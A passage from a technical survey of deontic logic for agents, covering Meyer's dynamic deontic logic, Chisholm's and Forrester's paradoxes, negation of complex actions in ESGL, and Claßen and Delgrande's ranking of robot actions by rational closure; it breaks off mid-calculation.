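A brutal murderer commits both violations, V1 and V2, while a gentle one need only commit V1. Neither rule follows from the other, and nothing makes murder obligatory.

Meyer and colleagues use the same device for obligations about states. In one example, there should be no error in a system, there should be a warning if there is an error, and there should be no warning otherwise. If each rule has its own operator (O1, O2 or O3), the rules are consistent even when an error occurs, because opposite requirements under different operators do not contradict each other.

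Numbering also helps with duties that conflict only for a time. In overseas trade, a seller who hands goods to a carrier receives a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership. The seller sends the bill to a bank, which then pays for the goods. Suppose the seller is obliged to send the bill, but the bank ought not to have it unless the seller has the money. Sending the bill then violates the rule about payment, and not sending it violates the duty to send. With a single V, the seller would face a violation either way. Numbered violations make it clear that the seller ought to send the bill and that the bank's payment will put things right. Meyer and colleagues interpret the rule about payment as a prohibition on stopping halfway.

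### The four courses in Chisholm's case

Dynamic logic distinguishes versions of Chisholm's puzzle by the order of the actions. In the version that is easiest to express, the conditional duty comes after the choice to visit or not: you ought to visit a friend; if you visit, you ought to send thanks afterwards; if you do not visit, you ought not to send thanks. In symbols, these are O(visit), [visit]O(thank) and [not-visit]O(not-thank). It follows that you ought to visit and then send thanks, and that if you do not visit, you have committed a violation and are forbidden to send thanks. PDeL cannot express the puzzle's last sentence, that you do not visit, because [α]φ describes only what would be true if someone did α.

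In Chisholm's own version, telling comes before helping. Meyer's translation is:

- O1 help: you ought to help.
- F2(not-tell; help): it is forbidden not to tell and then to help.
- F3(tell; not-help): it is forbidden to tell and then not to help.

Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, their sequel of 2021, examine this translation on the assumption that a violation, once committed, persists. Suppose that the agent performs one action at a time, and let reading stand for any action that is neither telling nor helping. The formulas lead to the following violations:

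| Course | Violations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| tell, then help | V1 | The first action is not helping. |
| tell, then read | V1, V3 | The first action is not helping, and the agent tells and then does not help. |
| read, then help | V1, V2 | The first action is not helping, and the agent helps without having told. |
| read, then read | V1 | The first action is not helping. |

The paper lists V1, V2 and V3 for telling and then not helping. V2 does not follow, because the rule behind it applies only when the first action is something other than telling. The formulas do not exclude V2 here, but nor do they exclude it for any other course. The slip does not affect the paper's conclusion that telling and then helping is better than telling and then not helping.

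Claßen and Delgrande object that telling and then helping should not be a violation, since it is what the rules require. It counts as one because O1 help requires the very next action to be helping. The table also shows that telling and then helping leads to the same violation as reading twice, so the translation does not distinguish the best course from doing nothing for the neighbour. An agent that minimised violations would instead help immediately, without telling, and then read, because the formulas count no violation in that course.

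Requiring help as the second action instead of the first can repair the translation. Telling and then helping now leads to no violation, reading and then helping leads to V2, reading twice leads to V1, and telling and then reading leads to V1 and V3. This works only if the agent should help at exactly the second step. Claßen and Delgrande's repair instead allows help at any time within a fixed number of steps.

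Even with the repair, the logic does not determine which violations are worse. Counting them gives the same order as Hansson's semantics for this example, with telling and helping ranked best and telling without helping ranked worst. But counting would make two trivial breaches worse than one murder. Someone therefore has to rank the combinations of violations by hand, and ten rules produce 1,024 combinations. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge that this gives the designer some flexibility, such as treating some violations as more severe than others, but their main objection is that the ranking ought to follow from the rules.

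The assumption that violations persist is also questionable. It fits murder, which nobody can undo, but in the trade example it would leave the seller in violation even after the bank has paid.

Meyer and colleagues concede that a translation closer to the English would be much better. The English rule states what should be done before helping, but PDeL only allows reasoning forward from an action to its results.

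### Not knocking and then opening

Because Oα is defined as [not-α]V, every obligation depends on what not-α means. For a single action this seems clear, since not knocking is doing something other than knocking. It is much less clear for a sequence, such as when a robot has walked to a door and ought to knock and then open it.

In their 2020 paper, Claßen and Delgrande compare several definitions of not doing a complex action. The simplest uses logical negation, so that Do(not-δ, s, s′) means ¬Do(δ, s, s′). Every situation except the one reached by knocking and then opening the door would then be a possible result of not performing that action. These situations include S0, the situation before the robot walked to the door, so the robot could return to an earlier situation by not performing the action.

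Dynamic logic has a similar option. It treats an action as a set of pairs of states, one before the action and one after, so the negated action could be the set of all other pairs. Meyer and colleagues discuss this option but note that Meyer purposely did not adopt it in 1988. It would also bring back inheritance, so a duty to murder gently would imply a duty to murder. Every gentle murder is a murder, so every pair that is not a murder is also not a gentle murder. If every pair that is not a gentle murder leads to V, then every pair that is not a murder does too.

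An obvious improvement on plain negation is to allow only situations that the agent can still reach:

Do(not-δ, s, s′) stands for s ⊑ s′ ∧ ¬Do(δ, s, s′),

where s ⊑ s′ means that s′ is s itself or comes after s. This rules out time travel, but longer courses of action still cause trouble. Knocking and then opening does not end in the same situation as knocking alone, so it counts as a way of not knocking. With Meyer's definition of obligation, a robot that ought to knock would violate this duty by knocking and then opening the door. It would even be in violation before it did anything, because remaining in s also counts as not knocking.

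Meyer holds that the negation of a sequence should satisfy this equation:

not-(δ1; δ2) = not-δ1 + δ1; not-δ2

The robot can avoid the sequence of knocking and then opening by doing something other than knock, or by knocking and then doing something other than open. For the sequence to be obligatory, a violation must follow in both cases. This gives the law that a sequence is obligatory if and only if its first part is obligatory and its second part is obligatory after the first is done.

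Heinrich Wansing proposed in 2004 that refraining from a sequence means refraining from each of its parts, so that not-(δ1; δ2) is not-δ1; not-δ2. Jan Broersen objected the same year that this may be too strong in many contexts, and the door example supports him. A robot that knocks and then waits has not refrained from knocking, so under Wansing's definition it has not refrained from the sequence of knocking and then opening. If Oα is defined as [not-α]V, the duty to knock and then open would therefore not make it a violation to knock and then wait.

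The table shows which courses each proposal counts as "not knocking and then opening", starting from the moment when the robot reaches the door.

| Course | Plain negation | Reachable situations only | Meyer | Wansing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return to S0 | yes | no | no | no |
| knock, open | no | no | no | no |
| knock, open, wait | yes | yes | no | no |
| knock, wait | yes | yes | yes | no |
| wait, open | yes | yes | yes | no |
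| wait, wait | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Meyer's answers seem the most sensible, but Claßen and Delgrande found his semantics too involved for their purposes in 2020. They chose to negate only programs that take exactly one action:

Do(not-δ, s, s′) stands for ∃a. s′ = do(a, s) ∧ ¬Do(δ, s, s′).

An agent refrains from δ by performing a single action that is not a way of doing δ. The definition applies to *guarded actions*, which are single actions that may be preceded by tests and choices of object, and to anything built from them with negation, choice and ×. For example, the guarded action πx. (Dusty(x)?; pickup(x)) means picking up something dusty. The robot can refrain from this by waiting or by picking up something clean.

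Within this fragment, programs form a Boolean algebra, so negation, choice and × obey the same laws as "not", "or" and "and". Every single action counts as either doing δ or not doing δ, never both. However, the fragment does not contain the sequence "knock, then open". If we applied the definition to it anyway, knocking would already count as not doing "knock, then open", since no single action is a sequence of two.

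### Negation one step at a time

In 2021, Claßen and Delgrande built a logic called ESGL around Meyer's proposal. ESGL replaces situations with *traces*. A trace is an infinite sequence of time points that specifies which fluents are true at each point and which action comes next. A program is a constraint on traces. For example, "knock, then open" admits every trace that begins with these two actions.

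This change makes it easier to combine programs of different lengths. Under the 2020 definition, the robot cannot jointly perform "knock" and "knock, then open", because the two programs never end in the same situation. In ESGL, the joint action is "knock, then open", because any trace that begins with "knock, then open" also begins with "knock".

ESGL defines what a program admits by rules for taking a step and rules for being finished. Each step follows the next action in the trace and leaves a remainder of the program to execute. The main rules for negation are these:

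- *Single action.* To execute not-α, take one step with any action other than α, and finish.
- *Sequence.* To execute not-(δ1; δ2), either execute not-δ1, or follow δ1 step by step until it can finish and then execute not-δ2.
- *Choice.* To execute not-(δ1 + δ2), execute not-δ1 and not-δ2 jointly.
- *Test.* The negation of φ? is finished, without taking a step, if φ is false.
- *Pick.* To execute not-(πx.δ), avoid δ for every value of x.

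A trace that begins with knock and wait executes the negation of "knock, then open". Its first action is a knock, which rules out not-knock but completes the first part of the program. The rest of the trace must then execute not-open, and waiting does so. If the trace begins with wait, that one step is enough, and the robot may open the door afterwards. If it begins with knock and open, no rule applies after the knock, so the trace does not execute the negated program.

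The paper proves three theorems about ESGL. The first is that ESGL satisfies five equations that Meyer thought any reasonable negation should satisfy. One is the equation for sequences. The other four are that double negation cancels out, that not-(δ1 + δ2) equals not-δ1 × not-δ2, that not-(δ1 × δ2) equals not-δ1 + not-δ2, and that the negation of "if φ then δ1, else δ2" equals "if φ then not-δ1, else not-δ2".

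The second theorem is that PDeL's axioms are all valid in ESGL and its rules of inference are sound there. Everything provable in PDeL is therefore also valid in ESGL, including 36 theorems that Meyer lists about obligation, permission and prohibition. ESGL also covers tests, picks and iteration, which Meyer's action language lacks. Doing δ zero times counts as doing δ*, and nobody can avoid that, so the negation of δ* is impossible and an obligation to do δ* is trivially true.

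The third theorem is that ten of the twelve laws of Boolean algebra hold for all programs, but the two laws about a program and its negation do not. Some programs δ have traces that execute neither δ nor not-δ, and some have traces that execute both.

Claßen and Delgrande give the program (a + a; b); c as a counterexample. Let a be knocking, b be waiting and c be opening the door. The robot first either knocks or knocks and waits, and then opens the door. Suppose it knocks, waits and opens the door.

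1. This course performs the program. The robot chooses "knock, then wait" as the first part and then opens the door.
2. It also performs the negation. Knocking alone is one way to complete the first part, and the robot's next action, waiting, is something other than opening.

The problem is that the first part can end at two different points, and the rule for sequences lets the negated program use either one. Claßen and Delgrande leave open whether this is undesirable. They note that it is already possible in PDeL and conflicts with none of the results about obligation.

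It seems undesirable for a robot following such an instruction. If the program is obligatory, Meyer's law for sequences implies that opening the door is obligatory after every way of completing the first part, including just after the knock. Waiting at that point leads to a violation, although the instruction explicitly allows waiting. Meyer described a semantics without this defect in an appendix to his 1988 paper, but it uses sets of traces and is more complicated. The defect does not arise in the 2020 fragment, where every program takes exactly one step.

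Another drawback of traces is that each contains only one next action, whereas a situation in the situation calculus has a successor for every possible action. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge that this makes ESGL less expressive, but argue that it makes no difference to the usual planning question of whether a condition is certain to be true after a program. Prohibitions and obligations fit this pattern, because one can ask whether the action theory entails [δ]V. Permissions do not fit it, because P(knock) is meant to say that the agent can knock without a violation, but it is true of a trace only if the agent actually knocks next. P(knock) and P(wait) therefore cannot both be true of the same trace. To express that both actions are permitted, one has to say that the theory does not entail that either is forbidden.

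### Norms for whole sequences

PDeL derives the status of a sequence from the status of its parts. Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren question this kind of reduction in *Normative Properties of Sequential Actions* (in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, 2023). Drinking and then driving is commonly forbidden, but driving and then drinking is not, and one cannot work this out by considering each action in isolation. They also repeat an example from the philosophers Adam Bales and Claire Benn, in which a father may give each of his twin daughters up to ten pounds of pocket money, but it would be wrong to give one of them one pound and the other ten, although neither gift is wrong by itself.

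These examples are less of a problem for Meyer's definition than for logics that label each single action as good or bad. Drinking and then driving is forbidden under the law for prohibited sequences if driving is forbidden after drinking, which is how people normally understand the rule. But V has to depend on what the agent did earlier, so the state after drinking must contain some record of the drinking. The situation calculus has an advantage here because a situation is a complete history, so no one has to add the record, as they would in a logic whose states describe only the present.

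In Ju and Nygren's semantics, what is legal depends on the past. They interpret an action as a set of sequences of states, and specify for each sequence which continuations are legal and which are illegal. Their language has permissions and prohibitions that hold if the agent first performs another action. They give complete axiom systems for several versions of the logic.

Another of their examples is harder to handle in any logic based on [α]V. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any finite number of them without penalty, but God expels her if she takes infinitely many. Taking one more piece is always permissible. There is no last piece after which V could become true, and in ESGL a successful execution must end after finitely many steps. Practical rules rarely have this form, but the example shows that some prohibitions apply to a course of action as a whole.

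A related complaint is that [α]V depends only on the state in which α ends. If a robot breaks a rule halfway through a task and V is false again at the end, the task is not forbidden. One response is to assume that violations persist, which has the drawback already described. Another is to look at the whole process, as *A temporal dynamic deontic logic* (2018) does, using a constant that means the agent will do something bad in the next moment. It treats refraining from an action as doing something else. In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck present two logics that formalise refraining differently, which suggests that the question Meyer raised in 1988 still has no agreed answer.

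One can also define obligation without negating actions. Czelakowski's *Deontology of Compound Actions* (2020) starts from a task, given by a set of initial states and a set of final states. The obligatory compound action is the set of all sequences of single actions that lead from an initial state to a final one, and the agent complies by choosing one of these sequences. For instance, a student who has enrolled at a university has to complete some series of courses and exams that leads to a degree. This definition suits duties to achieve something. It is less natural for a rule of manners, such as knocking before opening a door, because the door ends up open whether or not the robot knocked. That rule would need a separate restriction on which transitions are permitted.

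### Seeing to it that

Philosophers have developed another approach to agency, called stit logic after the phrase "seeing to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in 1988. Its main operator, [i]φ, means that agent i sees to it that φ. Time branches into many possible futures, and at each moment an agent's choice narrows them. In the basic version of the logic, [i]φ is true when φ is true in every future that remains after i's choice. John Horty gives the example of a gambler who can see to it that he bets, because he bets in every future that remains after that choice, but who cannot see to it that he wins.

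Logicians discussed obligations in stit logic from the start. In 1999, Paul Bartha applied it to contrary-to-duty obligations by assigning degrees of ideality to whole histories. Horty gave the first extensive account of obligations in stit logic in 2001, and in his theory an agent's duties depend on comparing its choices. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, gives what he describes as the first sound and complete axiom system for a stit logic with both obligation and explicit time, and uses it to study the limits of contrary-to-duty reasoning over time. Stit logic also avoids the problem of negated actions, because "the robot sees to it that the door is open" is a sentence and can be negated like any other.

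It can do this because it has no names for actions and describes what an agent does only by the result. Claßen and Delgrande object that this makes rules about complex actions difficult to express. For example, a robot can "see to it that the door is open" whether it knocks first or opens the door without knocking. One could add a sentence that records whether the robot has knocked, but this is the same bookkeeping that obligation fluents needed. In Golog, "knock, then open" is already a program, and a rule can refer to it directly.

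## Obligations as defeasible rules that rank courses of action

In their 2020 paper, Claßen and Delgrande write an obligation as a rule that links two Golog programs. The rule δ ⇒ γ means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. A set of such rules ranks the agent's possible next actions, where 0 is ideal and higher numbers are worse. The designer writes only the rules. There are no obligation fluents to update, and the designer doesn't have to decide by hand which violations are worse, as they would with Meyer's numbered violations.

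Forrester's gentle murder is a good test of this idea because it requires comparing two bad acts. Writing its second rule, that anyone who murders should do so gently, first requires a way to express "gently" in the situation calculus.

### The manner of an action

An action term such as close(door) combines a verb with an object. Such a term is enough for ordinary planning, because the door ends up closed however the agent closes it. Social rules often also depend on how the action is done. Letting a door slam bothers nobody in a loud factory, but in a library one should close it gently. Similarly, people may eat pizza with their hands, but not steak.

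The obvious solution is an extra argument, as in eat(pizza, hands). Claßen and Delgrande reject it because the designer would have to foresee every manner that a rule might mention, and actions would acquire long lists of arguments that seldom matter. They instead reserve the last argument of every action for a finite set of *aspects*, which they put after a semicolon:

- close(door; {}) is closing the door in any manner.
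- close(door; {gently}) is closing it gently.
- close(door; {gently, quickly}) is closing it gently and quickly.
- close(door; {not-gently}) is closing it, but not gently.

An empty set of aspects leaves open how the action is performed. Each aspect in the set narrows the ways of performing the action, so an action with more aspects is more specific. For example, closing the door gently is always a way of closing the door.

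This follows from how the notation expands. Each action has an ordinary last argument y, which stands for the particular manner in which the agent acts, and a fixed predicate HasAspect(y, c) is true when manner y has aspect c. The term close(door; {gently}) is short for a small Golog program:

πy. (HasAspect(y, gently)?; close(door, y))

The agent picks some gentle manner and closes the door in that manner. The program for close(door; {}) does not test for any aspect, so every execution of the program that tests for gentleness is also an execution of this one. Successor state axioms can usually ignore the manner. For example, a person stops being hungry after eating a pizza in any manner y. If the manner affects the outcome, as when a vase breaks unless the robot is gentle, the axiom can refer to HasAspect.

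Aspects are logically independent. For every finite set of aspects, an axiom of the theory guarantees that some manner fits that set. Some manner is therefore both gentle and rough, although nobody can move a vase that way. A designer who wants the opposite of "gently" should write not-gently instead of adding "roughly" as a separate aspect.

### Programs that take one action

The rules also need a way to combine requirements. Claßen and Delgrande add *joint actions* to Golog, with this definition:

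Do(δ1 × δ2, s, s′) stands for Do(δ1, s, s′) ∧ Do(δ2, s, s′).

An agent performs δ1 × δ2 by acting in a way that both programs allow. If walking, singing and talking are three single actions, then (walk + sing) × (sing + talk) allows only singing. The program walk × sing has no executions, because no single action is both walking and singing, so × does not mean doing two things at once. This is also why gentleness has to be an aspect here. Meyer's translation of the gentle murder made being gentle a separate action that the murderer performed together with the murder, which would be impossible with Golog's ×.

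Both sides of a rule must belong to the *guarded-action fragment*, the one-action programs to which Claßen and Delgrande restrict negation. An action with aspects belongs to the fragment because it expands into a pick, a test and a single action. The fragment also includes πa. a, the program for doing any one action. Claßen and Delgrande write this program as ⊤, the symbol that stood for a tautology in Hansson's O(q/⊤). Its negation, ⊥, is a program that cannot be executed.

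Because the fragment is a Boolean algebra, one can simplify a set of rules in the same way as a formula of propositional logic. Two programs are equivalent (≡) if they lead to the same situations from any starting point. The following equivalences do most of the work below:

- δ × ⊤ ≡ δ and δ + ⊥ ≡ δ
- δ × not-δ ≡ ⊥
- δ1 × (δ2 + δ3) ≡ (δ1 × δ2) + (δ1 × δ3)
- If δ1 is more specific than δ2, then δ1 × δ2 ≡ δ1 and δ1 × not-δ2 ≡ ⊥.

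By the last of these, nobody can murder gently while refraining from murder.

### Rules and their material forms

An unconditional duty to do γ is the rule ⊤ ⇒ γ, since the agent is always going to do something. Forrester's two rules become:

- The prohibition: ⊤ ⇒ not-murder(jones; {})
- The gentleness rule: murder(jones; {}) ⇒ murder(jones; {gently})

Smith does not appear in these terms because he is the only agent. Forrester's third sentence, that Smith does murder Jones, corresponds to a situation whose last action is the murder, not to a rule. The rules determine how bad that situation is.

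Each rule has a *material form*, which Claßen and Delgrande write as M:

M(δ ⇒ γ) = not-δ + γ

An action complies with the rule if it is a way of doing γ or if it is not a way of doing δ. For a set of rules R, M(R) is the joint action of the material forms of all the rules in R, so it allows exactly the actions that comply with every rule.

Using material forms alone would repeat a failure of standard deontic logic, where O(m → g) added nothing to the prohibition on murder. Anyone who refrains from murder already complies with the gentleness rule, so adding that rule to the prohibition does not change which actions comply fully. The rule has to distinguish among the actions that break the prohibition.

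### Sorting the rules by how exceptional they are

Claßen and Delgrande take their ranking method from research on generalisations with exceptions. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor asked which conclusions one can sensibly draw from defeasible statements of the form "if α, then normally β". One of their examples has three such statements: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly.

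If we read all three statements as material implications, there can be no penguins, since a penguin would have to both fly and not fly, but there can still be other birds. Lehmann and Magidor call a condition exceptional when the material forms of the statements together imply that it is false, so being a penguin is exceptional and being a bird is not. They then set aside "birds fly", whose condition is not exceptional, and keep the two statements about penguins. These two are consistent with there being penguins, so the sorting stops with penguins one level above ordinary birds.

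The levels determine which further statements follow. As summarized in *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019), "if A, then normally B" follows when A-and-B is less exceptional than A-and-not-B. For example, it follows that green birds fly and that black penguins do not. The set of all conclusions that follow this way is the *rational closure* of the original statements.

The same method works for actions if we replace each ingredient with its counterpart:

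| Rational closure | Ranking of actions |
|---|---|
| possible world | situation that the agent can reach by one action |
| sentence | program from the guarded-action fragment |
| "and", "or", "not" | ×, +, not- |
| the sentence is consistent | the agent can execute the program |

A sentence is consistent if it is true in some possible world. A program is executable if it leads to some situation. Because the fragment obeys the laws of Boolean algebra, executability can take the place of consistency throughout the method. From a situation σ, it works as follows:

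1. Let R0 be the set of all the rules.
2. A rule δ ⇒ γ is *exceptional* for R0 if the agent cannot execute M(R0) × δ. In other words, every way of doing δ breaks at least one rule in R0.
3. Let R1 contain the rules that are exceptional for R0. Let R2 contain the rules in R1 that are exceptional for R1, and so on until the set stops shrinking.
4. The *rank* of the situation after an action is the smallest i for which the action complies with every rule in Ri.

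Every action complies with an empty set, so M(∅) is ⊤. The sorting takes few steps because each set is smaller than the one before until the sorting stops. Sorting ten rules requires at most 55 tests of whether the agent can execute a program.

Claßen and Delgrande chose rational closure because it is simple and well understood, although it was made for reasoning about what is normal, not what is ideal. Delgrande's *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (2020) uses conditional obligations to derive a different ordering. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses separate orderings for normality and ideality.

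### The gentle murder worked out

Let m stand for murder(jones; {}) and g for murder(jones; {gently}). The calculation is the same for a robot if m stands for move(vase; {}) and g for move(vase; {gently}). In both cases g is more specific than m. The rules are ⊤ ⇒ not-m and m ⇒ g.

**The set R0** contains both rules. The material form of the prohibition is not-⊤ + not-m. Since not-⊤ is ⊥, this simplifies to not-m. The material form of the gentleness rule is not-m + g. Together they give

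M(R0) ≡ not-m × (not-m + g) ≡ (not-m × not-m) + (not-m × g) ≡ not-m + ⊥ ≡ not-m.

Smith can comply with both rules only by refraining from murder, written not-m. To test whether a rule is exceptional, we combine not-m with the rule's condition. The prohibition's condition is ⊤, and not-m × ⊤ ≡ not-m. Smith can execute this by doing anything other than murder, so the prohibition is not exceptional. The gentleness rule's condition is m, and not-m × m ≡ ⊥. This rule is exceptional because Smith cannot meet its condition without breaking the prohibition.

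**The set R1** contains only the gentleness rule, so M(R1) is not-m + g. Combining it with the rule's condition gives

(not-m + g) × m ≡ (not-m × m) + (g × m) ≡ ⊥ + g ≡ g.

Smith can execute g, so the gentleness rule is not exceptional for R1.

**The set R2** is therefore empty, and every action complies with it.

| Smith's next action | The robot's next action | Complies with | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
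| anything but murdering Jones | anything but moving the vase | R0, R1, R2 | 0 |
| murdering Jones gently | moving the vase gently | R1, R2 | 1 |
| murdering Jones, but not gently | moving the vase, but not gently | R2 | 2 |

Hansson's semantics needs this order to be supplied, but here the rules produce it. The gentleness rule has no effect in R0, because the prohibition there already excludes every murder. It takes effect in R1, which no longer contains the prohibition.

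The ranking depends on both rules. If we delete the prohibition, gentle murder and not murdering both have rank 0. If we replace the gentleness rule with a rule that Smith should not be gentle, gentle and non-gentle murder swap ranks.

The ranking also does not depend on the effects of murder. Adding axioms about death or broken vases would not change it, because the calculation uses only the foundational axioms and the structure of the action terms. The ranking is the same from every starting situation.

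### Touching and moving the vase

Claßen and Delgrande mention the vase only in a footnote and do not work it out. Their wording is slightly different from the version above, since the robot ought not to *touch* the vase, but if it has to move it, it ought to do so gently. A direct translation gives the wrong result:

- ⊤ ⇒ not-touch(vase; {})
- move(vase; {}) ⇒ move(vase; {gently})

The unique names axioms make touching and moving different actions, so every way of moving the vase counts as not touching it. Moving the vase gently therefore complies with both rules and has rank 0, so the robot may move it at any time if it does so gently.

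The prohibition therefore has to cover both actions:

⊤ ⇒ not-(touch(vase; {}) + move(vase; {}))

Now the gentleness rule is exceptional, as it was for Smith. The robot's next action has rank 0 if it neither touches nor moves the vase, rank 1 if it touches the vase without moving it or moves it gently, and rank 2 if it moves it in any other way. The logic treats one action as a kind of another only if the difference between them lies in their aspects or the designer writes that relation into the rules.

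We can also add a further fallback. Suppose that if the robot moves the vase but not gently, it should at least move it slowly:

move(vase; {not-gently}) ⇒ move(vase; {slowly})

This rule is exceptional for R0 because of the prohibition, and for R1 because of the gentleness rule, so it is the only rule in R2. Moves that are slow but not gentle have rank 2, and moves that are neither slow nor gentle have rank 3. In this example, the rank equals the number of rules the robot breaks, but that is not true in general. With two unconditional prohibitions, one against moving the vase noisily and one against moving it fast, a move has rank 1 whether it breaks one or both.

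Claßen and Delgrande rank a longer course of action by adding up the ranks of its steps. A good action has rank 0, so it cannot make up for an earlier bad one.

### From ranks to obligations

The rules are what philosophers call *prima facie* obligations, general principles that other considerations may outweigh. What the agent ought to do *all things considered* depends on the ranking. Claßen and Delgrande define it with a two-place operator that corresponds to O(γ/δ):

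O(γ/δ) is true in a situation when the ways of doing γ are exactly the best ways of doing δ.

Here the condition δ is a course of action that the agent is considering. The definition does not depend on whether the agent has decided on δ or has any alternative to it.

In Forrester's example, O(not-m/⊤) is true, because the best actions overall are exactly those that are not murders. O(g/m) is also true, because the best murders are exactly the gentle ones. O(m/⊤), an unconditional duty to murder, is false. O(m/m) is true in Hansson's semantics but false here, because a brutal murder is a way of murdering but not one of the best ways.

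We can now see where Forrester's derivation fails. Of the assumptions that Robinson lists, Claßen and Delgrande have the two rules, and their treatment of aspects implies that a gentle murder is a murder. But two steps are missing:

- *From the murder to an unconditional duty.* The original argument used m → Og and m to derive Og. O(g/m) does not imply O(g/⊤), whatever Smith does.
- *From murdering gently to murdering.* The original argument went from Og to Om by inheritance. O(g/m) is true and O(m/m) is false, so inheritance fails even when the condition stays the same.

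Either gap alone would block the contradiction. Forrester suggested that the paradox might force logicians to give up a standard principle of inference. *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) calls this a desperate conclusion, since Forrester acknowledged that all of standard deontic logic would then be in trouble. That conclusion is less desperate for Claßen and Delgrande, who do not build on standard deontic logic and can rely on the ranking instead.

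Another way to avoid the contradiction is to drop duties that conflict with the facts. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), which also treats the gentle murder, a rule can yield an obligation only if that obligation is consistent with the facts. Once it is a fact that Smith kills, the prohibition seems no longer to yield a duty. In the ranking, the prohibition still counts against Smith, because even the gentlest murder has rank 1. The ranking seems closer to how people judge such a case.

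Giving up inheritance also solves Ross's puzzle, which Meyer's logic left unsolved. If mailing the letter is the best action, then O(mail/⊤) is true and O(mail + burn/⊤) is false, because burning the letter is not among the best actions. Similarly, a program γ is permitted given δ when every way of doing γ is among the best ways of doing δ. Permission to mail or burn the letter therefore implies permission to mail it and permission to burn it, as it usually does in English but not in standard deontic logic.

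Under this definition, a prohibition can hold as a rule without being an all-things-considered obligation by itself, a problem that Claßen and Delgrande do not discuss. Suppose that the robot ought not to touch the vase and ought not to ring the doorbell. The best actions are those that do neither, so "the robot ought to do neither" is true. But "the robot ought not to touch the vase" is false, because ringing the doorbell is a way of not touching the vase and is not among the best actions. Requiring only that every best way of doing δ be a way of doing γ, as Hansson does, would avoid this problem but would bring back Ross's puzzle and the truth of O(m/m). It would not bring back Forrester's contradiction, because the step to an unconditional duty would still be missing.

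### What the rules cannot express

The programs in these rules can include choices, tests and aspects, but each side of a rule describes a single action, so neither side can be "knock, then open". The programs also can't contain loops, so no rule can describe dusting objects until none is dusty. In their 2021 sequel, Claßen and Delgrande describe this fragment of Golog as very restricted.

The restriction suits prohibitions better than positive duties. A robot can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing something harmless. But an unconditional duty to do something is a duty to do it *next*. Suppose that the robot has two errands:

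- ⊤ ⇒ dust(shelf; {})
- ⊤ ⇒ water(plant; {})

No single action complies with both rules, so M(R0) is ⊥ and both rules are exceptional. R1 and every later set are therefore the same as R0. No action complies with any of these sets, so no action has a rank, not even the two that the rules require. Lehmann and Magidor have a similar category of formulas with "no rank", but for a finite set of statements it contains only formulas that are inconsistent with those statements. Here it contains everything the robot could do, although a person would do one errand after the other. A designer can avoid the problem with the single rule ⊤ ⇒ dust(shelf; {}) + water(plant; {}), but after dusting the shelf, the robot could comply by dusting it again.

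Another limitation is that the action theory has no preconditions. "The agent can execute the program" therefore means only that the program does not contradict itself; the agent may still be physically unable to carry it out. If a rule requires the robot to pick up the vase but its gripper is full, picking up the vase has rank 0 and everything the robot can actually do has rank 1. The ranking does not show that the duty is impossible to fulfil. Kalala and colleagues keep preconditions in their action theory, so an agent can lock a door only if it is at the door and the door is open.

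In their sequel, Claßen and Delgrande note that a program can include a precondition as a test, with φ?; α in place of α. The test's effect depends on where it goes in a rule. Let φ be the condition that the gripper is empty. If the test is part of the duty, as in ⊤ ⇒ (φ?; pickup(vase; {})), the robot cannot comply when its gripper is full, and again no action has a rank. If the test is part of the condition, as in (φ?; ⊤) ⇒ pickup(vase; {}), the rule requires nothing while the gripper is full, and every action has rank 0. The second version gives the sensible result, but the designer has to anticipate everything that could prevent the robot from doing its duty.

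Finally, the formalism has only one agent. Claßen and Delgrande suggest handling several agents by adding the performer to each action as an argument, so that murder(jones; {}) would become murder(smith, jones; {}). This would distinguish Smith's murder of Jones from someone else's, but every rule would still contribute to a single ranking, which does not record who has each obligation.

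## Duties to act before, after or within a time

Forrester's murderer performs only one action, so a ranking of single actions is enough to judge him. Chisholm's example involves two actions, telling the neighbour and then helping. The rule help ⇒ tell would misrepresent it, because both sides of such a rule describe the same action. No single action is both helping and telling, so every act of helping would break the rule.

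In their 2020 paper, Claßen and Delgrande therefore add two kinds of rule about pairs of consecutive actions:

- δ ⇒a γ: if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ immediately afterwards.
- δ ⇒b γ: if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ immediately before.

The programs δ and γ still describe single actions, but the material forms now take exactly two:

- M(δ ⇒a γ) = (not-δ; ⊤) + (⊤; γ)
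- M(δ ⇒b γ) = (⊤; not-δ) + (γ; ⊤)

Here ⊤ stands for any single action. A pair of actions complies with an "afterwards" rule if the first action is not a way of doing δ or the second is a way of doing γ. It complies with a "before" rule if the second action is not a way of doing δ or the first is a way of doing γ.

"Afterwards" rules suit duties of repair, such as not-help ⇒a apologise, which obligation fluents could already represent. "Before" rules add more, because neither obligation fluents nor Meyer's logic can directly express a duty that depends on a later action, such as the duty to telephone before a visit. Ranking pairs of actions allows the first to be judged in light of the second.

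The arrows ⇒a, ⇒ and ⇒b match the versions of Chisholm's puzzle that Meyer and colleagues distinguish, in which the conditional duty falls after, during or before the act it depends on. To combine ⇒ with the other two in one set, a designer must first add an arbitrary second action to the one-step rule, because a one-action program and a two-action program never end in the same situation.

### Ranking the four courses

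Chisholm's first three sentences become these rules:

1. ⊤ ⇒a help: whatever the agent does first, it ought to help next.
2. help ⇒b tell: if the agent is going to help, it ought to tell the neighbour just before.
3. not-help ⇒b not-tell: if the agent is not going to help, it ought not to tell the neighbour just before.

The fourth sentence, that you do not help, corresponds to the courses whose second action is something other than helping, and is not a rule.

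Let h stand for helping and t for telling. The material forms are:

- Rule 1: (not-⊤; ⊤) + (⊤; h), which simplifies to ⊤; h because nobody can execute not-⊤.
- Rule 2: (⊤; not-h) + (t; ⊤)
- Rule 3: (⊤; h) + (not-t; ⊤)

Rule 1 requires the agent to help second, so rule 2 requires it to tell first. Rule 3 permits this because the agent does help. To comply with all three rules, the agent must therefore tell and then help, so M(R0) ≡ t; h.

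The test for exceptional rules works as before, except that each rule's condition now goes into the step it describes:

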